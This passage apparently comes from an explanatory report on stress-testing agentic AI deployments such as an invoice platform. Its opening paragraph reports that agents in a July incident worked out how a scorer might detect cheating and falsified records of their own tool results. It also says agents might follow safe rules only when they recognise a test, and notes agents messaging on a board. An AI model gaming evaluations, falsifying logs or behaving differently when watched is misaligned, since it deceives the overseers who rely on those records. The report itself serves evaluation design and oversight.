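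Agents may also recognise a test. In July, many of them used the published ExploitGym paper to work out how the scorer might detect cheating, and some then tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results, all small trials, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked, and the incident does not show that being in a test made them behave better. But agents that can tell a copy from the live platform might follow the safe rule only in the copy. Operators can make this less likely, though they cannot rule it out, by replaying real invoices, and they can keep the records where agents cannot alter them.

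Any distribution based on logs can miss rare shocks. If a kind of shock occurs once in ten years on average, three years of logs have a 74 percent chance of containing no example. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends using simulation to extend stress tests beyond the logged data, but simulation cannot show how often such shocks occur. If experts cannot agree on a probability, the operator should leave the shock out of the yearly figure and report separately how many copies fail if it happens.

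Better logs would help with some of these cases. OpenAI attributes the July incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages between the agents. Yet one of its internal teams had seen an agent use a message board in late May, so this kind of event was already known by July.

Finally, a single number can give false assurance. Reid and colleagues warn that a company might justify a deployment with a test that misses critical failures. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) suggests that AI companies test how different models interact and publish the results, as they now publish a "model card" describing each new model. The invoice platform's card would have to list the shock distribution, the four-week wait and the software version beside the 79 percent. It would also have to include the fact that corrupting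 three agents is enough to cause a failure, though the public version should not name those agents.
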